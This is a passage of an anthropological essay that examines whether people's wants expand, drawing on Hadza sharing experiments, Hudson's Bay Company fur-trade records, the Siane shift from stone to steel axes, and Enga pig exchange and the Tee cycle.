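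Thomson and colleagues found similar customs when they coded 666 passages about four African forager groups. These included frequent moves, widespread sharing, leaders who cannot give orders, decisions by consensus, and ridicule or shunning of people who act superior. Three of the groups mostly ate food soon after getting it. The fourth put more work into things it would use later, such as stored food, and had fewer levelling customs. One group cannot establish a pattern, but this difference is what one would expect if lasting property is harder to equalise.

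These African groups are also unusual. In a preliminary search of writing on foragers worldwide, the team found more passages describing some hierarchy than passages describing equality, though they caution that their search terms may have skewed the result. The Hadza and the Ju/'hoansi are therefore near the egalitarian end of foraging societies, and if even they include people who want more than their neighbours have, the case that human wants are naturally modest is weak.

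### What Hadza adults did in private

If levelling customs hold people back, people should take more when nobody can see them. Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025) tested this with 117 Hadza adults in *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, which PNAS Nexus published in February 2026. The fieldwork took place at 11 camps in 2019, according to Vestal's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*, a report from the lead author's university.

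The researchers photographed everyone in a camp and then saw each participant alone. They put the participant's photograph face up on the ground and a campmate's photograph face down beside it, so the participant knew the other person was from the camp but not who it was. A coin flip decided which of the two started with eight tokens and which with four. The participant could then give tokens, take tokens or leave the split unchanged. Each token was worth one dried banana chip, a food the Hadza like. Earlier games had usually allowed people only to give, although much real sharing happens because someone asks or takes.

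Of the participants who started ahead, 40.9% gave some tokens away and 30% took more from the person who had less. Of those who started behind, 58.8% took tokens, and many took more than the two needed to make the shares equal. The most common choice in both situations was to take everything, which participants did a little over 21% of the time. Shares came out roughly equal only when the participant started behind.

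The Hadza were much more willing to correct an inequality that hurt them than one that helped them. Participants divided the same 12 tokens in both versions, so a person who cared only about the final shares would have chosen the same split whichever pile they started with.

This agrees with a broader argument by Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*. They point out that even the most equal societies on record are unequal in several ways, including skill, influence over decisions, the standing of men and women, and number of children. They propose calling a society egalitarian when its circumstances let most people secure their own food, status and independence. On this account, nobody gets far ahead because nearly everyone can successfully resist being ordered about and insist on a share, even if nobody desires equality.

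Stibbard-Hawkes told Dolan (2026), in *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers*, that the Hadza share food very evenly and are no more or less generous than anyone else. He has objected to readers who conclude that forager equality is a myth. The equality takes effort, and the arguing and grumbling that go with it can be stressful.

Many anthropologists and economists think instead that people share because they prefer fairness, whether they were born with that preference or learned it from the rules they grew up with. Four in ten participants who started ahead gave food to someone who would never know who had given it, and a few gave even when they already had less. When Hadza foragers ranked their own reasons for going out to get food, they put showing skill, sharing and feeding their families near the top, and other people's complaints and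 requests very low. People may not admit to giving under pressure, but the ranking is still some evidence against the view that pressure is the main reason they share.

Outside foraging societies, people sometimes keep a sharing rule without anyone enforcing it. *A norm about harvest division is maintained by a desire to follow tradition, not by social policing* is a study of subsistence farmers who work land jointly with another household. Of 31 partnerships that had divided a harvest, 20 had split it equally, even though the researchers had looked for partnerships that divided theirs differently.

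In another set of experiments, Hadza people chose how many honey-filled straws to put into a common pot. Science News' *The way hunter-gatherers share food shows how cooperation evolved* reports that as people moved between camps, their contributions followed the norms of their current camp, not a fixed personal level of generosity. They seem to do roughly what the people around them do rather than follow an internalized rule of generosity, which would have stayed with them from camp to camp.

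The data make a widespread private taste for equality unlikely, because someone with that taste would have split the tokens six and six from either starting point. They are weaker evidence against the idea that people have internalised a narrower rule, such as "share big game" or "give when a campmate asks", because the experiment involved no big game and nobody asked. In Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer 'Egalitarianism' Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026), Stibbard-Hawkes says that the Hadza expect people to share hunted meat but have very different ideas about cash and grain, and they may see banana chips from a researcher as more like cash and grain. The researchers also ran no public version of the game, so they could not measure how much more people would have given with the whole camp watching. But whichever rule people follow in public, many of them privately wanted more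 than an equal share.

### When goods and markets arrived

If constant moving and constant requests kept possessions down, people should acquire more once they settle in one place. Lee returned to /Xai/xai in 1999 and described it in a postscript to his Christmas story. Most families had replaced their grass huts with mud-walled houses. The village had a school, a clinic and a diesel-pumped well, and two thirds of people's food came from fields, shops and drought relief. The Ju/'hoansi had built up small herds of cattle in the 1970s and 1980s, but in 1995 the government destroyed every animal in the district to stop an outbreak of lung disease. They received cash compensation but were slow to buy new cattle, and many found wage work more attractive than farming. They clearly wanted some of what had become available, but were in no hurry to accumulate property.

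John Yellen, an archaeologist who mapped Ju/'hoansi camps around Dobe, described an earlier stage of the change in *The Transformation of the Kalahari !Kung* (Scientific American, 1990). By the mid-1970s, families with money were buying beads, clothes and blankets, often far more than they could use, and keeping them inside their huts in metal trunks, many with locks. People had also begun to build their huts further apart and move some hearths indoors, although they still said everyone ought to share.

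The locks suggest that the old rule had not disappeared, since people would not need to hide blankets if their neighbours never asked for them. Yellen's evidence fits the view that earlier generations would have kept more if they could, but does not prove it. The settled families had more to buy as well as more places to hide it, and it is hard to know whether their grandparents would have wanted twenty strings of beads.

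The Hadza offer a cleaner comparison, because some of them live near tourists and others do not. The endowment effect is people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. In one experiment, Jack Knetsch gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered each group a swap. About 90% of both groups kept what they had, although people who could choose between the two picked each about half the time.

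Apicella and colleagues repeated the experiment with 91 Hadza adults. Each received a randomly chosen packet of biscuits and could exchange it for a different packet, and then did the same with a lighter. People with no special attachment to their own things should have swapped about half the time. In isolated camps people swapped 53% of the time, but in camps near the village of Mangola they swapped only 25% of the time.

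Safari companies had started bringing tourists to the Mangola camps, about one carload a week during the high season in 1995 and between ten and twenty by 2010. The Hadza there sold them bows and arrows and spent the money in the village. Apicella and colleagues think it unlikely that people who were already attached to their belongings had moved towards Mangola. Fewer than 4% of the social ties they recorded among camps on the two sides of the lake crossed it, and people in camps further from the village were no more willing to swap once the researchers allowed for region.

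Bowles proposes that a new preference has to show up in situations unlike the one where people acquired it, and by that test this is fairly good evidence of a changed preference. Trading one packet of biscuits for another with a researcher is not much like selling a bow to a tourist, and no price or income had changed in the experiment. Apicella and colleagues cannot say what caused the change, since people near Mangola met new goods, wages, ideas of ownership and the habits of Westerners all at once. The result also concerns only attachment to what one has. It does not show that the isolated Hadza wanted fewer things, since someone who readily swaps one lighter for another might still have liked to keep both.

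The 2026 experiment points in the same direction. Participants with more experience of the outside world, measured by schooling, paid work and familiarity with national Swahili culture, were less likely to take tokens when they started with fewer, though Stibbard-Hawkes told Dolan that the effect was modest. In his interview for Spokane Public Radio's *Are people wired to be greedy or generous?* (2026), Smith suggested that people who deal with markets learn to respect other people's property, and that this leads to more inequality because they no longer take when they have less. If he is right, contact with markets made people more protective of property in general, both their own in the biscuit experiment and other people's in the token game. However, the Hadza did not enter schools or jobs at random, so people who were already willing to put up with having less may have got on better outside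 the camps.

The best evidence on whether foragers' wants were limited comes from the account books of the Hudson's Bay Company, an English firm founded in 1670. The company bought furs from Cree, Assiniboine and Ojibwa hunters at York Factory, a trading post on Hudson Bay. *Agents of their Own Desires* (Carlos and Lewis 2001) uses its yearly records of purchases and sales to calculate how much the hunters received for their furs. In 1730 the company took in furs that it valued at 47,656 beaver skins and gave goods and gifts worth 33,734 skins in return, so the price of furs was about 71% of the official rate. After French traders moved into the region in the 1730s and competed for furs, the price rose to 115% of the official rate by the early 1750s.

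A hunter who wanted only a fixed set of goods would have needed about 38% fewer furs at the higher price. He could have rested in the time he saved, as Sahlins's account of foragers would suggest. Carlos and Lewis tested this in *Trade, Consumption, and the Native Economy* (2001) by fitting a model of consumer behaviour to the company's accounts. They found that when furs fetched more, hunters instead put more effort into trapping and bought more European goods, and that what they bought also changed.

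| Share of spending at York Factory | Before 1720 | By 1770 |
|---|---|---|
| Guns, powder and other hunting goods | Over 60% | About 30% |
| Kettles, blankets and other household goods | About 10% | Just over 5% |
| Tobacco | 15–20% | 15–20% |
| Cloth, beads and other luxuries | About 15% | Almost 30% |
| Alcohol | None at first | As much as tobacco, or more |

Alcohol accounts for part of the increase, and traders elsewhere in North America used it to draw people into debt and dependence. But Carlos and Lewis estimate that in 1740 the company's 458 gallons came to fewer than five small drinks a year per person in the region. Even if the 5% of people who did the trading drank it all, they would have had about two drinks a week. The rise in cloth, beads and jewellery is harder to explain by addiction.

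The York Factory accounts are therefore evidence against the idea that hunters wanted only a fixed quantity of goods, but they do not show that wants changed. Hunters whose preferences stayed the same could have bought more when furs fetched more, and spent a larger part of a larger income on luxuries, as people in most places do. The hunters had also been trading with Europeans for decades by 1716, so the accounts cannot show what they would have wanted before anyone offered them tobacco.

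The Cree were also selective about what they bought from the Hudson's Bay Company. They rejected hatchets with tiny cracks, because water froze in the cracks and split the blades. In 1739 the head of the post sent London a list of nineteen complaints, including kettles with weak ears and rings too wide for women's fingers. The Cree were not interested in wearing the English sheepskins the company tried to sell them. The company also offered brass bracelets at four marten skins a pair but never sold any, because the hunters cut up its old kettles to make their own.

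## The Siane of New Guinea: what men did with the time that steel axes saved

The Siane, gardeners in the highlands of eastern New Guinea, numbered about 13,000 in the early 1950s and lived mainly on sweet potatoes. In 1933 they still used stone axes to clear land and build fences and houses. By 1953 steel had completely replaced stone, and men needed far less time to grow about the same amount of food.

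The anthropologist Richard Salisbury lived with the Siane from November 1952 to November 1953. He described their change from stone to steel axes in his doctoral thesis, *Economic Change among the Siane Tribes of New Guinea* (1957), which he signed Salisbury-Rowswell, and in a book, *From Stone to Steel* (1962).

### How steel reached the Siane

In 1930 two gold prospectors, M. J. Leahy and M. Dwyer, passed just outside Siane country and offered a man a steel axe for a pig. He refused, but eagerly accepted a strip of small shells sewn onto bark. When Leahy crossed Siane territory in 1933, people took his party for spirits of the dead. They collected its tin lids and scraps of paper, and killed pigs, hoping the rubbish would turn into shells. After some weeks they decided the visitors had been men.

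Europeans then stayed out of most of Siane country until 1945. Steel came instead from peoples near the airstrips and a mission, who passed on axes and shells as payments for brides and pigs. Axes fitted easily into such payments. Highlanders had traded stone axes widely before 1933, often in ceremonial exchange (Burton 1984, *Axe Makers of the Wahgi*). Important men received the first steel axes, but each needed only one for his own work. Other men could borrow the rest, since the Siane let clansmen use any tool that was idle. Soon every man had an axe, and axes became a minor item in ceremonies.

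For twelve years the Siane had better tools but no government, wages or shops, so they are an unusually good case for studying what people do with saved labour. The main complication is that large numbers of shells arrived along with the axes.

### Three kinds of goods

The Siane sorted goods into three classes and exchanged each with different partners. Food, houses, clothes and everyday tools were "things of no account". Members of a clan, a self-governing group of about 200 people, gave these to one another freely and kept no tally. Tobacco, salt, nuts and a body oil were "small things", luxuries that a man gave to friends and to his mother's relatives when they visited from other clans. He expected about as much in return when he visited them.

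At weddings, births, initiations, funerals and peace-makings, one clan publicly presented another with valuables such as shells, bird-of-paradise plumes, feather headdresses and pigs. The Siane word for such a presentation is *gimaiye*, so Salisbury called this sphere of life *gima*. The givers kept a bundle of bamboo chips, one for each valuable they had given, and removed a chip for each valuable they got back. They could feel superior to the other clan until it had repaid them. A man who contributed to many payments also gained influence in his own clan, and wearing many shells showed that others trusted him to pass them on.

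The Siane kept the classes of goods separate. A man who gave a shell for a meal would have seemed mad, or bewitched by the person who fed him. Siane preferences are therefore hard to judge, because nobody ever had to choose between buying a shell and buying sweet potatoes. But every activity took time, so the way men divided their days is the best evidence of how they ranked food, comfort and status.

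### The time budgets

From June to October 1953 Salisbury recorded how twelve men of one clan, Antomona, spent their days. He chose youths, married men with and without children, "big men" (men with influence but no formal office) and two village officials. Each week he tracked three of the men without telling them, by watching them work, talking to them on the path, or asking relatives how they were. He counted their activities in whole and half days, for a total of 213 days. He then estimated how men would have spent the same time with stone axes.

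| Share of men's time | Stone axes (estimated) | Steel axes (1953) |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing, fencing and planting with the clan | 55% | 22% |
| Garden work, building and hunting in smaller family groups | 25% | 16% |
| Crafts and other time at home | 1% | 12% |
| Ceremonies, court cases and fighting | 6% | 18% |
| Visiting friends | 3% | 6% |
| Sick | 10% | 10% |
| Government work, mission services and football | None | 17% |

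Salisbury counted the first three rows as subsistence work, which fell from about 80% of men's time to 50%. He treated the ceremonies row as *gima*, and in his summary put it at about 5% of men's time when they used stone axes.

The stone-age column depends on one estimate. Salisbury's best informant told him, as they walked home from timing garden work, that the job would have taken three times as long with stone axes. When Salisbury asked other men whose work he had watched, they said three to four times, and he used the lower figure. Of the 46 days of clan work he had recorded, 36½ involved an axe. He tripled those and left the other 9½ unchanged, which gave 119 days, about two and a half times as many. He did the same for work in smaller groups, assumed that men had been sick as often and had visited friends a little less, and assigned the remaining time to ceremonies and crafts.

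The 6% for ceremonies is therefore a remainder, and it depends heavily on the estimate of how much longer work took with stone axes. If it took only twice as long, the same method puts garden work, building and hunting at about 60% of men's time, leaving nearly as much time for ceremonies and crafts as men had in 1953. If it took four times as long, those tasks would have needed more time than men had.

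Salisbury had some evidence for his middle figure. The Siane agreed that men once had to start on the next garden as soon as they finished one, and that they went to the clan's gardens about every second day, compared with every third day in 1953. Early explorers had also found plenty of food in the highlands, so men with stone axes cannot simply have grown much less. There is good evidence that men came to work less in their gardens, but the size of the increase in ceremonies is uncertain.

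The 18% includes 4% for court cases, which took up much more of the officials' time than other men's. The study may have missed the busiest ceremonies, because each clan held its great Pig Feast only every three years and Antomona's next one was about two years away. Of the 17 points of new activity, 10 were work for the government that the law required, such as carrying baggage for its patrols, so a large part of the time that steel saved went on things that men had not chosen.

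Salisbury did not record women's days because their routine seemed regular. He estimated that they spent 80% of their time on subsistence, 10% at home sick or menstruating, and 5% each on visits and ceremonies. He assumed that they had done the same in stone-age times, since their tools and the area under crops had hardly changed. The finding that women gained no time is therefore a reasonable inference. Women also looked after the pigs, and men needed more pigs for the larger ceremonies. If herds grew, as Salisbury suspected, women may have worked longer so that men could give more away.

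Although steel axes saved men time on growing food, the area under crops rose only slightly. The idea that people work only until they have a fixed amount of food fits the Siane quite well, though data from the Aché and other foragers mostly went against it. The Siane seem to have wanted a fairly steady supply of sweet potatoes and a great deal more of other things.

### More shells, higher bride-prices and stronger men

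Before contact, a bride's clan received two or three broken pieces of gold-lip shell, a headband of cowrie shells, some plumes and at least one pig. One payment in 1953 included 14 gold-lip shells, four headdresses, a length of cloth and a pound note, though the clan that made it was fairly wealthy. Families also made payments more often. A man with one son and one daughter could expect to give about 28 gold-lip shells and more than 30 other valuables between his marriage and his death.

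Salisbury had no direct evidence of how the higher prices had spread, but he suggested that villages near European settlements, which had plenty of shells, offered more for brides and attracted women from further out. The villages that lost women would then have had shells but too few wives, so they offered more to villages further out still, and the higher price spread a few miles each year. Even in 1953 people were angry that wives were leaving their husbands for richer villages. Men were offering many more shells for roughly the same number of women, as people on the Northwest Coast of America would offer many more blankets for a fixed number of titles.

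The inflation made important men more powerful. Earlier, a young man could use the pigs his wife raised to repay the people who had contributed to his bride-price. Once payments had grown several times over, those pigs covered a much smaller share, and he depended for longer on older men who received valuables from many exchanges. Salisbury compared these men to the entrepreneurs of the Industrial Revolution, because they grew richer and more powerful without producing anything.

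They even received much of what young men earned away from home. In 1950 youths began leaving to do contract labour for 18 months at a time, first on the coast and later in the goldfields as well. One nineteen-year-old earned £13 10s and brought home goods worth about £12. He gave away more than half of them, mostly to officials, big men and the heads of families. Salisbury also listed the property of two men aged 25. One had returned from the coast and owned goods worth about £4. The other had stayed at home but headed a family group, and he owned goods worth nearly £10.

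Men also used the extra time for exchange. Informants remembered weddings attended only by the couple's close relatives and one or two big men, whereas by 1953 whole villages came. This is better evidence of a change than the time budget, which relies on a threefold multiplier. Men fought more too. Salisbury heard of three large wars in one valley between 1938 and 1945, but of only four village burnings in the previous 25 years, though he did not think his list was complete. The government later stopped the fighting, which left men more time for other activities.

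It is hard to say how much of this came from saved time and how much from the shells. More shells would have raised bride-prices even if men had kept their stone axes. But men needed free time to attend weddings, argue over payments and visit other clans, and they had little of it when they used stone axes.

Salisbury thought that men had always wanted to do more of this but had lacked the time and shells. The history supports him. The man who turned down a steel axe for a strip of shells, and the people who sacrificed pigs in the hope of turning tin lids into shells, wanted valuables badly before steel had saved anyone any time.

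### Ten months of trade at fixed prices

When Salisbury arrived, he needed food, firewood and help. The nearest shops were two days' walk away, so he became the only supplier of European goods in an area of more than 200 square miles. He paid for vegetables, eggs and services in coins at rates based on the government's, and let people exchange the coins for goods from his stock. Threepence bought a teaspoon of small cowrie shells or two teaspoons of salt. He kept his prices fixed and usually had enough of every small item, so any change in what people bought came from a change in what they wanted.

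At the start he nearly ran out of money. Villagers brought enormous quantities of food, and he bought it all to avoid offending anyone, until one village delivered about a quarter of a ton of cabbages and half a ton of potatoes. He made a speech and took only a few vegetables, expecting a riot. The villagers murmured approval, and that evening his neighbours told him he had been silly to buy so much.

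The record in *From Stone to Steel* runs from 17 December 1952 to 6 October 1953. The Antomona clan, who lived next to Richard Salisbury, changed their choices a good deal over this time.

| Share of what Antomona clan took | Valuables | Luxuries | Hard goods | Soap | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December to 1 January | 36% | None | None | None | 64% |
| 2 January to 13 March | 62% | 13% | 2% | 9% | 14% |
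| 14 March to 25 May | 24% | 32% | 8% | 10% | 26% |
| 26 May to 2 August | 15% | 33% | 6% | 6% | 40% |
| 3 August to 6 October | 28% | 21% | 14% | 14% | 23% |

Valuables here meant beads, small shells, bangles and face-paint. Luxuries were mainly salt, tobacco and newspaper for rolling cigarettes. Hard goods included matches, needles, nails, small knives, razor blades and kerosene. Salisbury took demand for hard goods as a sign that people wanted larger and more lasting things, since someone who buys kerosene probably has a lamp. He thought people treated coins as another valuable at first, but later saved them to buy big items in the shops. If he was right, demand moved from valuables to luxuries and then to durable goods.

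The first of these shifts is well supported. Other clans that traded often with him made the same change, and a comparison of clans at a single stage shows the same pattern. The four clans and tribes with the least experience of Europeans took 58% of their goods as valuables and 12% as luxuries, while the four with the most experience took 24% as valuables and 25% as luxuries.

The shift to durable goods is more doubtful. The least experienced groups took slightly more hard goods than the most experienced, 9% against 7%. Most of the apparent rise therefore depends on the cash, which Salisbury counted as a valuable in December and as money for a lamp in August. He did this because people rarely spent the early coins, while he saw later ones spent in the shops. But classifying the same coins differently at different stages makes the stages easier to find. The share of valuables also nearly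 doubled again in the last two months.

The falling demand for beads does not mean that men had lost interest in rank. The clan's whole trade with him came to about £27 in ten months. Men used his beads and bangles mostly to impress girls, placate their wives or look good in the village, whereas clans gave one another shells and plumes. In the same year, men were carrying pound notes to the town of Goroka, hoping to buy large shells.

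The record is more useful for showing how people came to want new things. Men who had returned from the coast in 1951 switched to luxuries after about a month. Youths and newly returned labourers followed after two months, and big men and married men with children after five. Women kept choosing valuables and cash throughout. Prices had not changed, so people either had enough beads or had learned from the others to want tobacco and salt. Salisbury thought both had happened. In most groups, demand for valuables dropped after the clan had taken about sixpence worth per man, which suggests they had enough. Men with more experience of Europeans changed first and others followed, which suggests learning.

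The returned labourers provide the best evidence that preferences changed. On the coast they had learned to smoke trade tobacco, wash with soap and spend money on whatever they liked. They kept these habits in the village, and several came to the anthropologist Richard Salisbury, embarrassed, to change pound notes into shillings so that they could buy luxuries. Men who had stayed at home thought of notes as valuables and would not have considered changing them. The labourers' behaviour meets Bowles's test that a new preference should still affect what people do in places unlike the one where they acquired it. However, the labourers had not left at random, and most were young men who might have taken to new habits anyway.

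Some wants depended on a man's position. Village officials had to look clean when they met government officers, and by the end soap made up two thirds of what they took. Big men could not be seen to ask for beads. One came to Salisbury's table, complained that Salisbury had ignored him, wrung a chicken's neck and threw the bird down. Salisbury threw down four sticks of tobacco in return, and they shook hands. As they talked, the man admitted he had really wanted beads.

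### Power, then comfort, then a new standard of living

Salisbury proposed that societies like the Siane change in a regular order when they become richer. At first they want no more food or shelter than before, and use their extra time and goods to gain power over one another through war or gifts. Prices rise until a bigger gift no longer brings much more influence. People then turn to comforts such as tobacco and salt. Eventually they see some comforts as necessities and invest in the equipment needed to keep having them. Their standard of living therefore rises in jumps, settling at a higher level each time.

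He found the same order elsewhere. The Maori of New Zealand first wanted axes and ornaments for ceremonial exchange, and firearms led to more warfare. From about 1840 they bought clothes and tobacco, and by 1849 they had built many flour mills. He also noted that the potlatches of the Northwest Coast had grown after steel tools arrived.

The Siane may have seemed to want power first and comfort later only because goods arrived in that order. The first European goods to reach them were shells and axes, which came as ceremonial payments. Tobacco, cloth and soap came in quantity only when labourers returned from the coast. People who could get shells in 1935 and soap in 1953 would acquire them in that order whatever they preferred. Salisbury's fixed-price trade partly answers this objection, because he offered his goods all at once, but he had no large shells to sell.

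It would count against Salisbury's sequence if people took the gains as rest or comfort before they competed harder for rank, or if they grew more food for themselves. It would also count against it if they kept raising the stakes in ceremonial exchange for generations without moving on to comfort, as the Enga of the western highlands may have done after a new crop arrived. Salisbury expected people to protect their food supply, but once the Tiv of Nigeria had money, they sold so much food to pay rising bride-prices that they had less to eat. He replied that money breaks down the barriers between kinds of goods, and he allowed for other disruptions from war and from outsiders who own the new equipment. With that many exceptions, it is hard to say what would prove him wrong.

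### The Yir Yoront

The best-known contrast is with the Yir Yoront, hunter-gatherers of Cape York in northern Australia. In *Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians* (1960, first published in 1952), the anthropologist Lauriston Sharp described how missionaries brought them steel axes. He wrote that they spent the time they saved sleeping, which he thought they were already very good at.

If he was right, power does not always come first. But the Yir Yoront did care about rank, and steel axes upset it. Older men had controlled the stone axes, and others had to borrow them. The missionaries gave steel axes to women and young men too, while the older men, who distrusted the mission, were slower to adopt them. Some older men ended up borrowing axes from people who had once borrowed from them. Men also lost interest in the yearly gatherings where they had traded spears for stone axes, and ties between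 trading partners weakened.

Among the Siane, by contrast, axes had come through the important men, along with many shells that gave everyone more to exchange. Siane men had bigger ceremonies to spend their time on, while the Yir Yoront had fewer. The two peoples may have wanted status equally but had very different chances to seek it. Steel probably also saved the Yir Yoront less time, since they were hunter-gatherers and had no gardens to clear. Taylor, in *Goods and Gods*, a later study of the Yir Yoront, describes Sharp's article as a demonstration of what indirect and unintended outside pressure can do. The article was not a study of how people spent their time, and Sharp's remark about sleep is an impression, not a finding from a time budget.

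Siane men rested too. The youths Salisbury followed spent about a fifth of their time at home, often sleeping after a night of courting in another village. He counted those days as subsistence work in his table.

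## The Enga of New Guinea: what a new crop did to exchange and rank

The Siane acquired steel axes, large numbers of shells and then a colonial government within about twenty years, so it is hard to tell which of these caused which changes. The Enga, who live further west in the same highlands, changed more slowly and with fewer outside causes. The sweet potato reached them through local trade, generations before they met any Europeans. Over the next two centuries or more, they fed the extra food to pigs and used the pigs to honour ancestors, make peace and win renown.

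Most of the evidence for those centuries comes from Enga elders. *A Historical Ethnography of the Enga Economy of Papua New Guinea* (Wiessner, Tumu and Pupu, 2024) draws on the histories of 110 tribes, which Wiessner and Akii Tumu, director of the Enga cultural centre, collected between 1985 and 1995. Men learned these histories in the men's houses and used them in public to argue over land and settle wars, so a speaker who distorted a story could expect someone to correct him. Clans describing the same event rarely contradicted each other on the main points. Genealogies go back ten to fourteen generations, but the earliest names stand for whole tribes and clans, and real people appear only from about the seventh generation before the present.

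### A crop that could feed pigs

In the oldest accounts, the Enga were few and had plenty of forest. Families in the lower valleys grew taro, yams and bananas, while people in the high country mostly hunted and gathered. In most areas, pigs appear in these stories only in passing. Men were considered equal to one another, as were women, but men and women lived apart and were not equals.

In *Connecting the connected* (2007), Wiessner compares the Enga with the Ju/'hoansi, who levelled anyone who got ahead. The Enga gave every man an equal start, with land and help towards a bride-price, and then challenged him to excel. Some men earned respect by hunting cassowaries (large, dangerous flightless birds) and sharing the meat. Others became a *kamongo*, or big-man, by speaking well, settling quarrels and helping clansmen with payments. A *kamongo* owned no more land than his neighbours. If the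 elders are right about this early period, men were competing for standing before they had much surplus to compete with.

Sweet potato grows at higher altitudes and on poorer soil than taro, ripens sooner and yields more per acre. It does not keep for long, but pigs like it and can eat it raw, so a family could store a good harvest by feeding it to them.

Wiessner and colleagues date the crop's arrival to roughly 350 to 450 years ago, though elsewhere in the same book they allow for as few as 250. In *History of agriculture in Papua New Guinea*, Bourke dates its adoption in the highlands to about 300 years ago, some decades after a volcanic eruption in 1665 covered the region in ash. His date is firmer because it is based on archaeology as well as oral history, whereas the Enga dates come from counting generations. The order of events in the Enga accounts is probably more reliable than any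 particular date.

The first effect was migration from the high country down to the valleys, where relatives often welcomed the newcomers because labour was scarcer than land. Eastern Enga took in 49 clans from outside. In the Ambum valley, in central Enga, newcomers and their allies fought a series of wars, forcing out 21 clans and taking 160 square kilometres of land. None of the 31 earlier wars that elders described had begun over land. The Enga population was perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 seven generations ago and reached 150,000 by 1980.

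Most households did not start raising many pigs straight away. According to Wiessner and colleagues, leaders soon saw what they could do with pigs, but ordinary people had little interest in the drudgery. Apakasa of the Depe Lyala clan, an elder they quote, said in 1990 that most people in the nineteenth century did not have enough pigs to join in the big exchanges and "simply were not interested in doing so". He was offering both a lack of pigs and a lack of interest as explanations for people who had died long before he spoke. Oral history can preserve for generations what people did, but it is much weaker evidence of why they did it.

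### The Kepele cult and the case for changed preferences

Wiessner and colleagues argue that the Enga used ritual, feasting and exchange to "reset values, preferences and motivations", and that this is how pigs came to matter so much. Their best example is the Kepele, a cult of western Enga. Hunting peoples of the high country first held it to initiate boys. After the move to the valleys, tribes turned it into a large gathering for the ancestors that reunited clans scattered by migration.

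Each clan brought posts, bark or other materials, and together they built the cult house. Boys drank "water of life" and learned secrets about the spirits. Inside the house, men made a woven figure of a male ancestor copulate with a female one, and fed them both pork fat. Every man in the host tribe, however rich, had to give exactly one pig. Guests came from far away to trade, dance, arrange marriages and eat pork. The researchers recorded 55 Kepele sites.

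The cult may have taught people to value pigs by making pork central to the most exciting days of their lives. But the one-pig rule could also have worked without changing anyone's tastes, because a man who disliked keeping pigs would still raise one if the whole tribe would notice him arriving without it.

There is better evidence of deliberate teaching in the Sangai, a bachelors' cult that began in central Enga. Young men spent four or five days in a forest hut with little food or sleep, learning long poems that named wealthy leaders and praised their achievements. Elders decided when they were mature enough to marry. But the elders were teaching boys to admire a kind of success that their fathers already admired.

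Families came to need pigs for war compensation as well as for ritual. Enga clans had long compensated their allies for men killed in battle, but gave little or nothing to the enemy, because a defeated clan could move away. By the middle of the nineteenth century the land was filling up, and clans that had fought each other had to go on living side by side, so they began to compensate their enemies too. The victim's relatives gave small gifts first, and the killer's clan returned live pigs worth more than the gifts. The payments could take two years or longer, and the relatives' expectation of a profit helped to keep the peace in the meantime. Even a family that only wanted to be left alone now had good reason to keep extra pigs.

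### Wars fought for the feasts

In central Enga, tribes started to hold what they called Great Wars, probably in the first half of the nineteenth century. These were tournaments that large alliances fought against each other every eight to twenty years. Ambone Mati, who saw two of the last ones, said they were "planned and planted like a garden for the exchanges that would follow".

The two sides fought on the land of other clans, so neither could win territory. The host clans housed and fed the warriors for weeks or months. Nobody was allowed to kill the leaders, but an enemy who caught one could pluck the plumes from his headdress. Four or five men died in each of the later wars, and their clans did not avenge them. At night the warriors courted young women from the host clans, and some couples married. When a war ended, young men walked home in tears because the fun was over.

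The two sides then spent two to four years repaying their hosts. After the last Great War, around 1940, more than twenty clans killed between 1,000 and 2,000 pigs in a single day. Several of the men who described these wars had fought in them, so the evidence about motives is much better than for earlier periods. These men talked about excitement, courtship and company as much as about rank.

Wiessner and colleagues credit the Great Wars with getting ordinary households to raise a surplus. But a household could raise only five to ten pigs at a time, which limited how large the payments could become.

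### How a round of the Tee worked

In eastern Enga, men along the salt and axe trade routes got around that limit. According to legend, a young man named Kitalini, who had no pigs, met three beautiful women who all wanted to marry him. He sent word down the trade routes asking for help, and within four days people had brought enough pigs for three bride-prices. Later he called everyone together and repaid them. The story is probably not literally true, but it shows how the exchange cycle called the Tee worked. A man could borrow from his partners' partners, far beyond his own relatives, as long as he repaid in public.

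By the late nineteenth century a full round had three stages and took four years or more.

| Stage | What people gave | Direction, if the round began in the east |
|---|---|---|
| Opening gifts | Piglets, salt, shells, tree oil, net bags | East to west |
| Main gifts | Live pigs, pearlshells, stone axes, cassowaries | West to east |
| Pork | Cooked meat from about half the pigs | East to west |

Suppose a man halfway along the route accepts a piglet and some salt from a partner to the east. This commits him to giving something better in return. He sends similar gifts to a partner further west. Later, clans at the western end start giving live pigs, one clan at a time. His western partner gives him six. When his own clan's turn comes, he adds two that his wife has raised and gives all eight to partners in the east. They eventually kill about half the pigs they have received and send pork back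 along the route. The next round goes the other way, so the partners who received his live pigs now give live pigs to him.

A man did not have to return more than he had been given. He could use some of the incoming pigs for a bride-price or a peace payment. Men competed to give away the longest row of pigs, each tied to its own stake on the clan's ceremonial ground.

For two or three generations the Tee joined only ten to twenty clans, and its most successful members gave away five to ten pigs. It grew much larger once leaders in central Enga belonged to both the Tee and the Great Wars. They used pigs from the Tee to pay for the wars and pigs from the wars to repay their Tee partners. To protect this position, they told their eastern partners that the lands to the north, where many of the leaders' pigs came from, belonged to savages.

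In time the tribes gave up the Great Wars, because the Tee brought them as much wealth at less cost. When Europeans arrived in the 1930s, the Tee connected some 40,000 people in 355 clans, according to a count by the anthropologist Mervyn Meggitt that Wiessner and colleagues cite. Their own estimate is more than 200 clans and 30,000 to 70,000 people.

At the height of the Tee, pigs ate up to two thirds of the sweet potato crop. With the better crop, the Enga could have worked less than they did. Studies in the 1970s found that men spent nearly four hours a day on gardens, fences and houses, while women spent about six on gardening, pigs and household chores. Those figures leave out childcare and the time men spent on war, ritual and exchange. Ambone Mati recalled that people held Great Wars when there were so many pigs that the women complained about the work. A large pig took five years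 or more to raise, and a woman did most of that work. Her husband gave the pig away in public, though she had a say in who received it.

Better nutrition was not the main reason people raised all these pigs. *Health Challenges of the Pacific Region* reports that sweet potato provided over 70% of the energy in diets studied in Papua New Guinea, and that highlanders got little of their nutrition from pork.

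### What organisers gained and risked

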